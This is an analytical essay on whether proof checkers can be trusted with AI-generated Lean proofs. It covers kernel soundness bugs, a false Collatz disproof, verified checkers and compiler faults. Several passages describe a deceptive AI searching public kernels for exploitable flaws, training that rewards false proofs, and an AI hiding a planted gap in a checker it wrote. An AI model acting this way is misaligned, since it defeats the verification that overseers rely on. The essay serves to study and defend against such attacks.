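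The shared term is larger than the independent one when *c* exceeds *p*₁*p*₂. This happens when about one failure in 1,000 has a shared cause if each kernel fails once in 1,000 times, and when about one failure in 100,000 does if each kernel fails once in 100,000 times. Very good kernels therefore need to be almost perfectly independent for multiplying their failure rates to be even roughly right.

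### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Engineers had hoped that failure probabilities would multiply in the same way in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter compares the outputs. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently.

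For an experiment by Knight and Leveson, students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from one specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

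Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But on 1,255 of the million tests, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. Some programmers measured the angle at one of the points and checked whether it was zero, forgetting that the points also lie on a line if the angle is 180 degrees. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared at both universities, so sharing a university did not explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. In a later analysis, Brilliant, Knight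 and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent such failures.

The experiment covered one small application, mostly written by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming is useless. Still, the pattern has reappeared with AI programmers. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared programs from 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language. Combining versions improved reliability on average, but the failures clustered in a few families of bugs that recurred across implementations. This matters here because AI systems have started to write kernels, including con-leche.

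### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof that he had produced with AI assistance. Both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

The disproof was false and something of a publicity stunt. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* explains that Kumar used it in launching his company, which relies on a different, formally verified checker. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it to Lean's developers, who had a fix within an hour.

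De Moura's postmortem traces the result to two unrelated flaws. The official kernel mishandled nested inductive types, which use themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. To process such a type, the kernel generates a simpler auxiliary type. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its constructors mentioned, the parameter vanished from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it, so that expression could be nonsense. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the error, but a program can bypass the front end and send a declaration straight to the kernel.

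Nanoda did check that expression, but the week-old version had a flaw in its check of projections, the expressions that extract one field from a structure. A projection includes the name of the structure's type, and nanoda did not verify that name. Kumar's proof used an expression that exploited this flaw and put it in the place that the official kernel skipped.

Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda flaw, and the fix was about a week old. According to de Moura, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested instead that models had recently become strong enough to find the kernel flaw. In either case, the hospital would have been safe with the latest nanoda but not with the previous week's version.

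### Flaws that kernels share

In the Collatz case the two kernels had different flaws, but kernels can also share a flaw, for example when code is copied from one to another. Lean4lean's code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's, so it lacked the same check. Running it as the second kernel would not have stopped the false disproof, even without any flaw in projections.

Separately written kernels can share a flaw too. The clearest case is the "is_prop" flaw, which Lean's developers fixed on 21 August 2026. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, a rule called proof irrelevance, even if one contains the number 0 and the other the number 1. If users could extract those numbers, they could prove that 0 = 1. The kernel therefore lets users extract a part of a proof only if that part is itself a proof, and it uses a function called is_prop to check whether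 this restriction applies.

The function computed the type of the expression's type, simplified it, and checked whether the result was Prop, the type of all propositions. Sometimes the simplification got stuck on an invalid result, and the function returned "not a proposition" instead of reporting an error, so the kernel lifted the restriction. According to the Lean Language Reference, nanoda also accepted the resulting proof of False. The developers believe that lean4lean, despite its origins, does not have this flaw. They had to fix the official kernel twice because another file contained its own copy of the faulty test.

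As with the mistake about points on a line, the programmers had overlooked a case. Lean may be especially prone to such shared mistakes because it lacks a full written specification. Thomas, who works on Lean tools, complains that Lean's type theory is implicitly defined as "whatever the kernel accepts". If so, anyone who writes a second kernel has to check unclear points against the first, and may copy its errors without copying any code.

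Lean Kernel Arena, which Breitner (2026) opened for discussion in January, gives some idea of how often checkers share flaws. By late November it was testing 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs. Six checkers, written in five languages, accepted one of these proofs, which is about nested inductive types, though none of the six belongs to `lake check`. The official kernel and nanoda now reject all 97, but this is less impressive because several of the tests are proofs that one or the other used to accept. The arena also has 30 corner cases with no required answer, and even the best checkers give different answers on some of them.

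### Whether a second kernel has caught anything

Paulson took the Collatz case as evidence against rechecking proofs with a second checker. He knew of no error that an independent checker had caught after a kernel missed it, and he compared storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't work either. De Moura's counterexample is a 2022 arithmetic bug in Lean's official kernel, which the independent checker nanoda caught.

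They may be talking about different things. A second kernel might reveal an unknown flaw, or it might reject an exploit already found by other means. The 2022 bug is probably the second kind of case. In March 2024, Carneiro still listed nanoda among the forthcoming external checkers for Lean 4, so it very likely rejected the exploit well after people knew about the bug.

The August 2026 release notes, together with de Moura's postmortem, allow a better test. They cover four flaws in the official kernel's own logic that survive export, and one in the runtime:

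| Flaw in the official kernel | Result with nanoda |
|---|---|
| Unchecked arguments in nested inductive types | Week-old version accepted Kumar's proof; updated version does not have the flaw |
| Level that can turn out to be the level of propositions | Rejected |
| Cached equality tests | Rejected both exploits |
| is_prop | Accepted |
| Overflow when counting references to an object in memory | Not affected |

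Paulson's statement is literally true. A person or an AI system found each flaw first, and none was discovered through a disagreement between two kernels. But the hospital needs a second kernel only to reject a false proof, not to discover flaws, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected false proofs that exploited three of the four logical flaws. De Moura's statement on 1 August that nanoda caught everything OpenAI's model had found was correct at the time, but it became false within three weeks.

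One shared flaw in four is far too small a sample for a reliable rate, but it gives a sense of scale. If a kernel failed once in 1,000 times and a quarter of its failures had a shared cause, *c* would be one in 4,000. Adding nanoda would then reduce the chance of a wrong acceptance by a factor of about four, rather than a thousand. Running it takes 16 minutes of processor time, so it would still be well worth adding.

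### Proofs that an AI has searched for

Even that estimate treats false proofs as accidental errors, not as the results of a search. The kernels' source code is public, so an AI can test false proofs on its own copies and submit only one that both kernels accept. The hospital never sees the failed attempts. The probability that both kernels accept a given false proof then matters much less than whether the AI can find one that they accept.

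The multiplication rule is still useful here, but with much larger probabilities. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the official kernel currently has a flaw the AI can find, and a 20 percent chance that nanoda does. If the flaws arise independently and the AI can always combine them, there is a 10 percent chance that it can fool both kernels. These figures are illustrative, but 50 percent does not look pessimistic for a kernel in which people and AI systems found four exportable flaws in about a month.

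A second kernel protects against a deliberate search mainly because flaws cannot always be combined. An attacker cannot simply put two exploits in the same file, because each kernel would reject the exploit meant for the other. The Collatz flaw was unusually easy to combine with others. According to the Lean Language Reference's notes on the July fix, that flaw by its nature allowed a proof to exploit unrelated bugs in another checker at the same time. The official kernel ignored one expression completely, so the proof could put anything there. The cached equality flaw seems much harder to combine with another, because nanoda would generate a correct recursor and every later step that relied on the faulty one would have to fool nanoda in some other way.

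This can happen without an AI intending to deceive anyone. AI companies train models to write proofs by rewarding those that Lean accepts, so a false proof that exploits a flaw earns the same reward as a real one. Max thinks some of the flaws that OpenAI reported may have surfaced this way rather than through deliberate searches, and is betting that an AI-generated Lean proof will mislead experts for at least 48 hours within a year. If a company also required nanoda to accept each proof, training would still reward false proofs that both kernels accept.

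Thomas, who has taken the other side of the bet, hopes that using many different kernels might make it intractable to fool them all at once. That depends on how many of the kernels are independent, and `lake check --paranoid` has perhaps three independent ones. The hospital could also use an unpublished kernel, so that the AI could not practise on it. But fewer people would have looked for flaws in that kernel, and the hospital would have to keep it secret from an AI that is good at finding things out.

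## Checkers that have themselves been proved correct

Extra kernels make it harder for a false proof to be accepted, but they cannot show that any one kernel is free of flaws. Another approach is to prove that a kernel is sound and have a machine check the proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026) of the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, calls such verified checkers the real fix for the flaws that AI models found in 2026. Two of the programs behind `lake check --paranoid`, con-leche and con-ron, are verified checkers.

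### What a soundness theorem says

At a minimum, a soundness theorem shows that every statement the checker accepts follows from the axioms by the rules of the logic. Someone must first write those rules down, which is awkward for Lean because it has no complete written specification. The theorem about con-leche instead shows directly that every statement the checker accepts is true in a mathematical model of the logic.

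A model assigns a mathematical object to every expression. In the usual model of Lean's logic, a type stands for a set, and an expression of that type stands for a member of the set. The type ℕ stands for the set of natural numbers. A true proposition stands for a set with exactly one member, and a false one for the empty set. One member is enough because Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal. The statement of total_unchanged is true, so it stands for a one-member set, and its proof term stands for that member. False stands for the empty set, so a proof of it would have to stand for a member that doesn't exist. A checker with this kind of theorem can therefore never accept a proof of False.

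To prove such a theorem, one starts with an empty file, which has a trivial model, and shows that whenever the checker accepts a new declaration, the model extends to cover it. This requires a lemma about each part of the checker. If the equality test returns "equal", the two expressions must stand for the same object. If the checker infers that *e* has type *t*, the object for *e* must be a member of the set for *t*. If it generates a recursor, the recursor's computation rule must hold in the model.

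Trying to prove the lemma about recursors would have exposed the cached-equality flaw in Lean's official kernel. The proof would have failed because nothing in the model corresponds to a recursor whose type disagrees with its computation rule.

### Why the proof must assume something stronger

If a checker accepts every valid proof in its logic, then proving that it never accepts a proof of False also proves that the logic is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits such proofs, because a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms.

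In rough outline, Gödel constructed, for any such theory *T*, a sentence *G* about numbers that is true exactly when *T* does not prove *G*.

1. If *T* is consistent, it does not prove *G*. Suppose it did. Then *T* could also prove that it proves *G*, since checking a proof is a finite calculation. But "*T* proves *G*" is equivalent to "not *G*", so *T* would prove both *G* and its opposite.
2. The reasoning in step 1 is elementary enough to formalise in *T*. So *T* proves "if *T* is consistent, then *G*".
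3. If *T* also proved "*T* is consistent", it would therefore prove *G*.
4. By step 1, *T* would then be inconsistent.

John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, met this limit in 2006. Inside HOL Light he proved that its logic is consistent without the axiom that an infinite set exists. To prove the full logic consistent, he had to add an axiom that supplies a larger universe of sets. Con-leche's proof is written in Lean, so it too needs an assumption that Lean's logic does not provide. According to de Moura, it assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent.

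A logic's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence even without Gödel's theorem, because an inconsistent logic proves everything, including its own consistency. A verified checker is valuable because the hospital no longer has to trust thousands of lines of kernel code, in which people and AI systems found several flaws in one summer. The hospital instead trusts an assumption about set theory that mathematicians have studied for decades without finding a contradiction.

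If a logic is consistent, some kinds of safety claim must be true when it proves them, but others may still be false. Suppose Lean proves that the infusion pump's dose never exceeds the limit, but the dose does exceed it at some particular second. A finite calculation would show this, and Lean can prove the results of finite calculations, so Lean's logic would be inconsistent. A consistent logic therefore cannot prove a false claim of the form "at every second, this calculation gives an acceptable result".

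A consistent theory can, however, prove a false claim about what eventually happens, the kind of claim made by "if air enters the line, the alarm will sound". For example, take standard set theory and add the axiom that standard set theory is inconsistent. If standard set theory is consistent, Gödel's theorem implies that the new theory is too, yet the new theory proves that a program searching for a contradiction in standard set theory will eventually find one, even though there is none.

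*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Lorenzo Bresolin and Marcello Mamino, 2026) rules out this sort of divergence between Lean and set theory for every statement in second-order arithmetic, the language of natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. Lean's logic proves such a statement exactly when standard set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals (a kind of very large infinite set) proves it. A Lean theorem about the alarm, stated in that language, is therefore as trustworthy as a theorem of that set theory, as long as the program that checked it implements Lean's logic correctly.

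### How con-leche came about

Breitner originally wanted what he calls a "verifying" checker, not a verified one. He asked Claude for it on 30 July 2026, two days after Lean's developers learned of the flaw behind the false Collatz proof. The checker would justify every step of every check in a small, separate proof system for set theory, rather than come with a theorem about itself. If it simplified one expression to another, for example, it would also prove that both stand for the same set.

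After a few weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use. One reason was the extra bookkeeping. Another was that whenever the checker applied a function to an argument, it had to show that the expression being applied stood for a function and that the argument was in its domain. This usually follows from established facts about the type system, but those facts had not yet been established for Lean, so the checker had to work out the types again each time. Breitner calls such extra work a "certification tax".

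The abandoned project had a useful by-product, a tool that builds any of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones and proves that the expected rules hold. This is close to the "honest toil" that Paulson recommends, though the tool works outside Lean's kernel.

Con-leche doesn't need a separate justification for each file, because its proof covers all files at once. Anthropic's Claude models Fable and Opus wrote both the program and the proof, under what de Moura calls "heavy supervision" by Breitner. The proof shows that every environment (collection of declarations) con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. The model follows the one Carneiro constructed for Lean's logic.

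The proof has not made con-leche slow. In October, de Moura reported that it checked Mathlib using 69% as many instructions as the official kernel, and took about 100 seconds on eight threads. By late November, Breitner's Lean Kernel Arena listed con-leche at 17 minutes of processor time on a single thread, compared with 34 for the official kernel.

The theorem does not guarantee that con-leche will accept valid proofs. In the arena it gave no wrong answers, but it declined 3 of the 97 invalid proofs and 6 of the 150 valid ones. One of those six is cedar, a large project and one of the arena's bigger tests. If con-leche declined the pump's certificate, the hospital would have to ask for a different proof or use another checker.

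Con-leche was soon used to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 17 million lines of Lean that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release and lists con-leche and con-ron among the checkers that accepted it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) separately records that con-leche and nanoda accepted the full export, nanoda in under 28 minutes.

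### What is circular and what is not

Con-leche is meant partly to protect users from flaws in Lean's official kernel, and it can do so even though that kernel checked con-leche's own proof. Suppose the official kernel has an unknown flaw. If con-leche's proof does not depend on the flaw, the theorem is still true, and con-leche will reject any false certificate that exploits it. The hospital therefore relies on the official kernel being right about one fixed proof, not about every certificate an AI may later send.

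A fixed proof is also much easier to defend. Anyone can recheck it with other kernels, and do so again whenever someone fixes a flaw. One of the arena's tests is named after con-leche and appears to be an export of its code and proof. Nanoda and most of the other checkers, which are written in several languages, accept it. Con-leche accepts it too, in about a minute and a half, but that adds little evidence, because a faulty checker might accept a faulty proof of its own soundness.

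However, an AI also wrote this proof. Breitner says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked. That is reassuring about the models of 2026, but proposals for provably safe AI are meant to withstand much more capable and deceptive systems. A deceptive model that wrote both the checker and the pump's certificate could leave a gap in the checker, exploit a kernel flaw in the soundness proof to hide it, and use the gap years later. Rechecking the soundness proof with kernels that the same model did not write makes this harder.

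The soundness proof of con-leche is itself a Lean proof, so it is circular as evidence that Lean's logic is consistent. If the logic were inconsistent, Lean would prove con-leche sound whether or not it was. Breitner hoped that a verified checker would also answer doubts about consistency, but someone who doubts the whole logic should gain no confidence from this proof. Someone who doubts only a particular feature, such as nested inductive types, can gain some by checking whether the proof uses that feature. Someone who already trusts the set theory has Carneiro's earlier argument on paper that Lean's logic is consistent, and con-leche's proof gives them evidence that the program implements that logic without mistakes.

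Lean's developers are now simplifying the official kernel's rules. As they change the logic, Breitner makes the same changes in con-leche and repairs its proof. If a change introduced an inconsistency, he should be unable to repair the proof.

### Con-ron and the translation from Rust

Con-leche's theorem is about its source code, which Lean's compiler turns into machine code. De Moura expects any remaining soundness bugs to be in that compiler or in Lean's runtime, including its code for large numbers. To guard against such bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then proved that the Rust version, con-ron, refines con-leche's checking algorithm. If con-ron accepts a proof, the algorithm would accept it too, so con-leche's theorem also applies to con-ron.

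Lean cannot reason about Rust code directly, so the proof relies on a translation. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes this translation. A tool called Charon takes one of the Rust compiler's intermediate forms of the program and converts it into a simpler language. A second tool, Aeneas, turns the result into Lean functions. Each function can return a value, stop with an error, or run forever. The refinement proof compares these functions with con-leche's.

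Charon and Aeneas therefore join the trusted computing base (TCB). If either mistranslated an operation, the theorem would hold for a slightly different program from the one on the hospital's server. Klaus and colleagues mention an analysis of Hax, a similar tool, that found its output did not always behave like the original Rust.

Aeneas also assumes the guarantees of Rust's borrow checker, the part of the compiler that prevents one part of a program from changing data that another part is using. The Lean version can therefore ignore memory, which makes the proof far shorter. But Rust programmers can mark code as "unsafe" to get around some of the compiler's checks, and Klaus and colleagues' pipeline does not cover such code. Any unsafe code in a checker's libraries therefore has to be trusted.

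The hospital can run both programs. A false proof that relies on a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime would then also have to exploit a bug in Rust's, and de Moura thinks it very unlikely that both have the same bug. Running both doesn't protect against a mistake in con-leche's theorem or its proof, because con-ron relies on the same theorem and proof. Checking Mathlib with con-ron takes only 10 minutes of processor time or less.

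### Where other soundness theorems end

Carneiro has worked for years on verifying lean4lean. He is formalising Lean's type theory, proving facts about it, and proving that lean4lean implements it. In August 2026, according to de Moura, the consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types, where the Collatz flaw lay. De Moura says Carneiro would have found the flaw when he reached that part. In early December, Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had completed the missing theory, but nobody had published it. A finished proof would give better evidence about the official kernel than con-leche's proof does, because lean4lean follows the official code closely.

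Candle's correctness proof extends further, to the machine code. Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented Candle in 2022 as a verified clone of HOL Light. It runs on CakeML, a version of the ML programming language whose compiler has also been proved correct. The combined theorem, proved in the proof assistant HOL4, is that every fact the machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. As in HOL Light, users run their own code alongside the kernel, and the theorem covers whatever code they enter. An untrusted AI could therefore send the hospital a proof script for Candle without the risk that OCaml's weaknesses create for HOL Light.

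Jared Davis's Milawa was verified down to machine code earlier and has a simpler logic, a first-order theory of recursive functions. Its kernel has 1,700 lines of Lisp. Davis and Myreen proved in HOL4 that the logic is sound, that the kernel implements it, and that the kernel never accepts a false statement as a theorem when it runs on Jitawa, a Lisp runtime verified down to x86 machine code. They did not need an extra assumption about set theory because HOL4's logic is much stronger than Milawa's.

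Milawa can also replace its own proof checker with a more powerful one. The user supplies the new checker and a proof that whatever it accepts also has a proof in the original system. Once Milawa has accepted this proof, it can use the new checker. Gödel's theorem does not prevent this, because the user does not have to prove that the logic is consistent.

The goal of Carneiro's Metamath Zero is to prove an even more modest theorem, that the verifier's x86 machine code accepts only statements that follow from the axioms the user supplies. This theorem does not imply that the axioms are consistent, so ordinary arithmetic is enough to prove it. In 2020, when the proof was still a goal, Carneiro reported that the verifier checked Metamath's whole library of set theory in under 200 milliseconds.

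| Checker | Logic | Where the theorem ends | What remains assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| con-leche | Lean's type theory | Lean source code | Consistency of the set theory; the kernel that checked the proof; Lean's compiler and runtime |
| con-ron | Lean's type theory | Rust source code, as Aeneas translates it | The set theory and kernel, as for con-leche; Charon and Aeneas; Rust's compiler and libraries |
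| lean4lean (unfinished) | Lean's type theory | Lean source code | As for con-leche |
| Candle | Higher-order logic | Machine code | A suitable set theory; HOL4; the instruction-set model |
| Milawa | First-order theory of recursive functions | Machine code | HOL4; the instruction-set model |
| Metamath Zero (as planned) | Any axioms the user supplies | Machine code | Those axioms; the instruction-set model |

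All six also depend on an operating system and a processor. For the pump, Candle's theorem covers more of the chain than con-leche's does, but AI systems write their largest proofs in Lean, which Candle cannot check.

### A verified checker inside Linux

A safety certificate often needs only a much weaker logic than Lean's. In *Keel*, Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) verified a checker for statements about machine words, the fixed-length numbers that processors work with. Lean's logic is strong enough to prove this checker sound without assuming anything about large infinite sets.

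Keel checks certificates for eBPF programs, small programs that users load into the Linux operating-system kernel. Linux first analyses each program to make sure it is safe, but the analysis is crude. For example, it rejects a program that writes *u* bytes into an 800-byte buffer and then up to 800 − *u* more. The second write can never go past byte 800, but Linux tracks its starting point and length separately. Because each could be as large as 800, Linux calculates that the write might reach byte 1,600. An earlier system, BCF, lets the user supply a proof in such cases, much as Necula conceived of proof-carrying code. The proof for this example has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes.

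BCF's checker, about 5,000 lines of C, was written solely to check untrusted proofs. While formalising it, Cai and colleagues found 13 previously unknown bugs. Some rewriting rules were wrong. For some kinds of step, the checker read the premises and then accepted the user's conclusion without checking it, and the 33-step proof contains one such step. The researchers forged certificates that could get unsafe programs past a safety check.

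Keel's developers first wrote a checker in Lean and proved it sound. They then wrote a version in a small subset of C, which they had defined inside Lean, and proved that it refines the first version and never misuses memory. They also proved that its running time and memory use grow at most in proportion to input size. This bound matters inside an operating-system kernel, where a hostile certificate could otherwise tie up the whole machine, whereas the hospital can stop a check that takes too long. In tests, Keel accepted every valid certificate that BCF's checker accepted and 16 more, rejected the forgeries, and was 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker overall.

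Cai and colleagues list what they still trust: the part of Linux that produces the formula to refute, their definitions of machine arithmetic and of the C subset, their description of the Linux functions that Keel calls, the program that prints the verified code as ordinary C, and the C compiler. The list leaves out the processor and Lean's kernel, which checked the proofs.

### Checkers built entirely by AI

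In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote every proof and line of code for a set of verified checkers, while people only stated what they wanted and reviewed the specifications. The programs check certificates from automated solvers, which search for a solution to a set of constraints or report that none exists. Most kinds of certificate have two checkers. One comes from a soundness proof in Isabelle, and the other is a faster Rust program that agents verified with Verus.

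Verus relies on a solver, z3, which has had dozens of soundness bugs. Philipp uses the new checkers to certify z3's answers, including those Verus needed to verify the Rust checkers. Using the Rust checkers alone would be circular, because a wrong answer from z3 might have led Verus to approve a faulty checker that then approved the wrong answer. The Isabelle checkers break the circle because their soundness proofs rest on Isabelle's kernel. Both checkers must accept z3's certificate, except for one group of queries that has only a single chain of checks.

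Each component has a manifest of what must still be trusted, and Philipp lists the whole trusted base and measures its size. The base includes Isabelle's kernel and code generator, the front end of Verus, two compilers, the code that reads input files, the human review of specifications, and the tools that stop agents from changing those specifications. In trials with deliberately planted defects, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforce the process let defects through in six places, which Philipp then fixed. These tools run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed. Philipp does not consider attacks on the hardware, the operating system or the machine that builds the software.

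A checker that has been proved correct can still report the wrong result if the proof leaves out the reporting code. In an early version of a Rust checker, the proof covered the decision to accept or reject a certificate but not the commands that reported the decision. In one test, a copy with those commands swapped still passed verification, and it printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. Philipp extended the proof so that a program with swapped commands no longer passes. The few lines that print the word and set the exit code must still be trusted.

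## The compiler and runtime that turn the checker into machine code

Con-leche's soundness theorem covers only the checker's source code. The machine code on the hospital's server also depends on Lean's compiler and on a runtime, the support code that manages memory and handles large numbers while the program runs. If either is faulty, a checker with correct source code can still accept a false proof. In 2026, people and AI systems found several such faults in Lean.

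### Faults in Lean's runtime and libraries

Lean's runtime counts the references a program holds to each object and frees the object's memory when the count falls to zero. The count had only 32 bits, and until August 2026 it could overflow. The runtime could then free an expression that the kernel was still using, and the same address might later hold something else, such as an expression the kernel had never checked. According to the Lean Language Reference, an attacker could use this to prove False on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. That figure makes sense if the count was signed, because a signed 32-bit number can reach about 2.1 billion, and that many references take up about 17 GB at 8 bytes each.

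No proof about a checker's source code would have revealed this fault, because expressions in Lean's logic are values that cannot disappear. Every checker written in Lean uses Lean's runtime, so the old runtime could have undermined even a verified checker.

The same release dealt with errors in GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on large numbers. Lean's kernel uses GMP when it tests whether two numerical expressions are equal, so a wrong product could lead it to accept a false equation. Versions of GMP before 6.3.0 had bugs that could in rare cases give wrong results, and Lean's portable Linux releases had been using version 6.1.2. Lean now requires 6.3.0. By default, its kernel also rejects any number that takes more than 128 MB to store (over 300 million digits). This limit keeps the kernel's arithmetic within the range where GMP has had plenty of use, which gives some protection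 against undiscovered bugs.

Lean's compiler causes another kind of problem. Some functions have a definition in the logic, which proofs use, and separate hand-written code, which compiled programs use because it is faster. The two are supposed to agree, but Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a string-slicing function for which they did not. For a one-byte slice at an extremely large position, the definition gave the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string.

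Trail of Bits, a security company, turned this mismatch into a contradiction with native_decide, a Lean proof method that runs compiled code and adds the result as an axiom. Lean could prove from the definition that the slice was empty, but native_decide "proved" that it contained text. Together these results implied that the empty string equals a non-empty one, which was enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

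The kernel made no mistake here. Lean lists the axioms behind each theorem, so the hospital can refuse any proof that relies on native_decide. But it cannot avoid compiled code entirely, because con-leche itself is compiled. If a function con-leche uses had this kind of mismatch, con-leche's theorem would describe a different program from the one on the server.

In spring 2026, Kiran Gopinathan, who later reduced the false Collatz proof to a short proof of False, found a runtime fault. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (Gopinathan, 2026) describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents had written in Lean and proved correct. Its main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data under 1 GB gives back the original. Gopinathan removed the proofs and documentation so that the AI model Claude would not know the code was verified, then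 had Claude attack it. In over 105 million test runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find one in the runtime underneath.

To store an array of *n* bytes, Lean's runtime reserved *n* bytes of memory plus 24 for a header. It computed this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, where numbers start again from zero at 2⁶⁴. If *n* was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum came to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes. A program reading a file into that space then overwrote the memory after it. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false size listed for its contents could trigger this.

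A proof checker also reads files that an attacker may have written. This fault put a checker at risk only if a file could determine how many bytes the checker tried to read at once. Claude also crashed lean-zip through its ZIP-reading code, which had no proofs.

### A compiler bug that changed a solver's verdict

An ordinary compiler can also make a correct program give the wrong verdict. The automated solver MiniSat reports "unsatisfiable" if a logical formula has no solution. Verification tools often use such solvers to search for a counterexample, such as a sequence of inputs that makes the infusion pump exceed its limit. "Unsatisfiable" then means the pump is safe.

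The organisers of the 2013 SAT Competition, a contest for SAT solvers, warned entrants about version 4.5.2 of gcc, a widely used compiler for C and C++. When compiled with it, MiniSat and solvers based on it might report "unsatisfiable" for formulas that have a solution, even though their source code was correct. A false "unsatisfiable" is the kind of error that matters most for safety.

The bug was already two years old. In *Could someone tell me what is wrong here?*, Soós (2011) had asked for help with a program of over 13,000 lines that failed for several people on different computers. Vegard Nossum had helped cut it to 101 lines. The short version printed "success" when gcc compiled it without optimisation, and reported failure at a common optimisation level. According to a message on the gcc-help mailing list (2011), gcc's developers fixed the bug two days after Soós's question. But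 in 2013, gcc 4.5.2 was still the latest version on the competition's computers, and the organisers had to install a newer one.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) showed how common compiler bugs were. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each print a single number. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the numbers. If the numbers differed, at least one compiler was wrong. This works only if each program has one correct answer, so Csmith has to avoid the C standard's 191 kinds of "undefined behaviour", which are errors, such as using a null pointer, after which a compiled program may do anything.

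Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of gcc compiled a comparison so that 1 came out greater than 255. Eleven of the wrong-code bugs in gcc and LLVM, another widely used compiler system, appeared even with optimisation turned off.

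These were random programs. A checker is one fixed program, so a compiler bug matters to the hospital only if it affects the checker's code. But an attacker with a copy of the compiled checker can search for a certificate that makes the checker run the affected code.

### CompCert's theorem

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues largely wrote and proved correct in Coq. Its main theorem relates a C program *S* to the program *T* that CompCert makes from it in assembly language, a readable form of machine code. Suppose CompCert compiles *S* without reporting an error, and *S* has no undefined behaviour. Then for every observable behaviour *b*:

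if *T* can behave as *b*, then *S* can behave as *b*.

A program's observable behaviour consists of its exchanges with the outside world, such as reading a file or printing a verdict, and whether it ever stops. A C program may have several permitted behaviours because the standard leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which it evaluates parts of an expression.

If someone has proved that a checker's C code never prints "accept" for a false proof, CompCert's theorem extends this guarantee to the assembly code. But the theorem guarantees nothing if the C code reads past the end of an array, because that is undefined behaviour. The proof about the C code must also rule this out, as Keel's does.

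CompCert compiles a program in many small passes, through a series of intermediate languages, and each pass has its own proof. The proof defines when a state of the old program matches a state of the new one. It then shows that whenever the old program takes a step, the new program can reach a matching state with the same observable events.

Suppose a line of C sets *d* to the smaller of *q* and *L*. The C program's state might match the processor's if one of the processor's registers (its small, fast storage slots) holds the value of *q*, another holds *L* and a third holds *d*. The proof has to show that if the states match before that line, they match again after the processor runs the instructions for it. Combining the proofs for all the translations gives the theorem.

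Deciding which values to keep in which registers is difficult. CompCert leaves this to unproven OCaml code and then checks the solution. If the solution is wrong, the check fails and CompCert produces no program. The hospital treats the untrusted AI the same way.

### What CompCert's users still have to trust

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined what CompCert's correctness theorem does not cover. The theorem starts from a data structure that represents the C program, not from the source file. Some of the code that reads the file has proofs, but much of it has none.

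Users also rely on CompCert's formal definition of C, which can differ from the C standard. In an example from Monniaux and Boulmé, a program has a 3-byte array *t*. One of its functions declares its own 4-byte *t* and, on the same line, a second array "as long as *t*". Under the standard, this refers to the new *t*, but CompCert used the old one and made the second array a byte too short.

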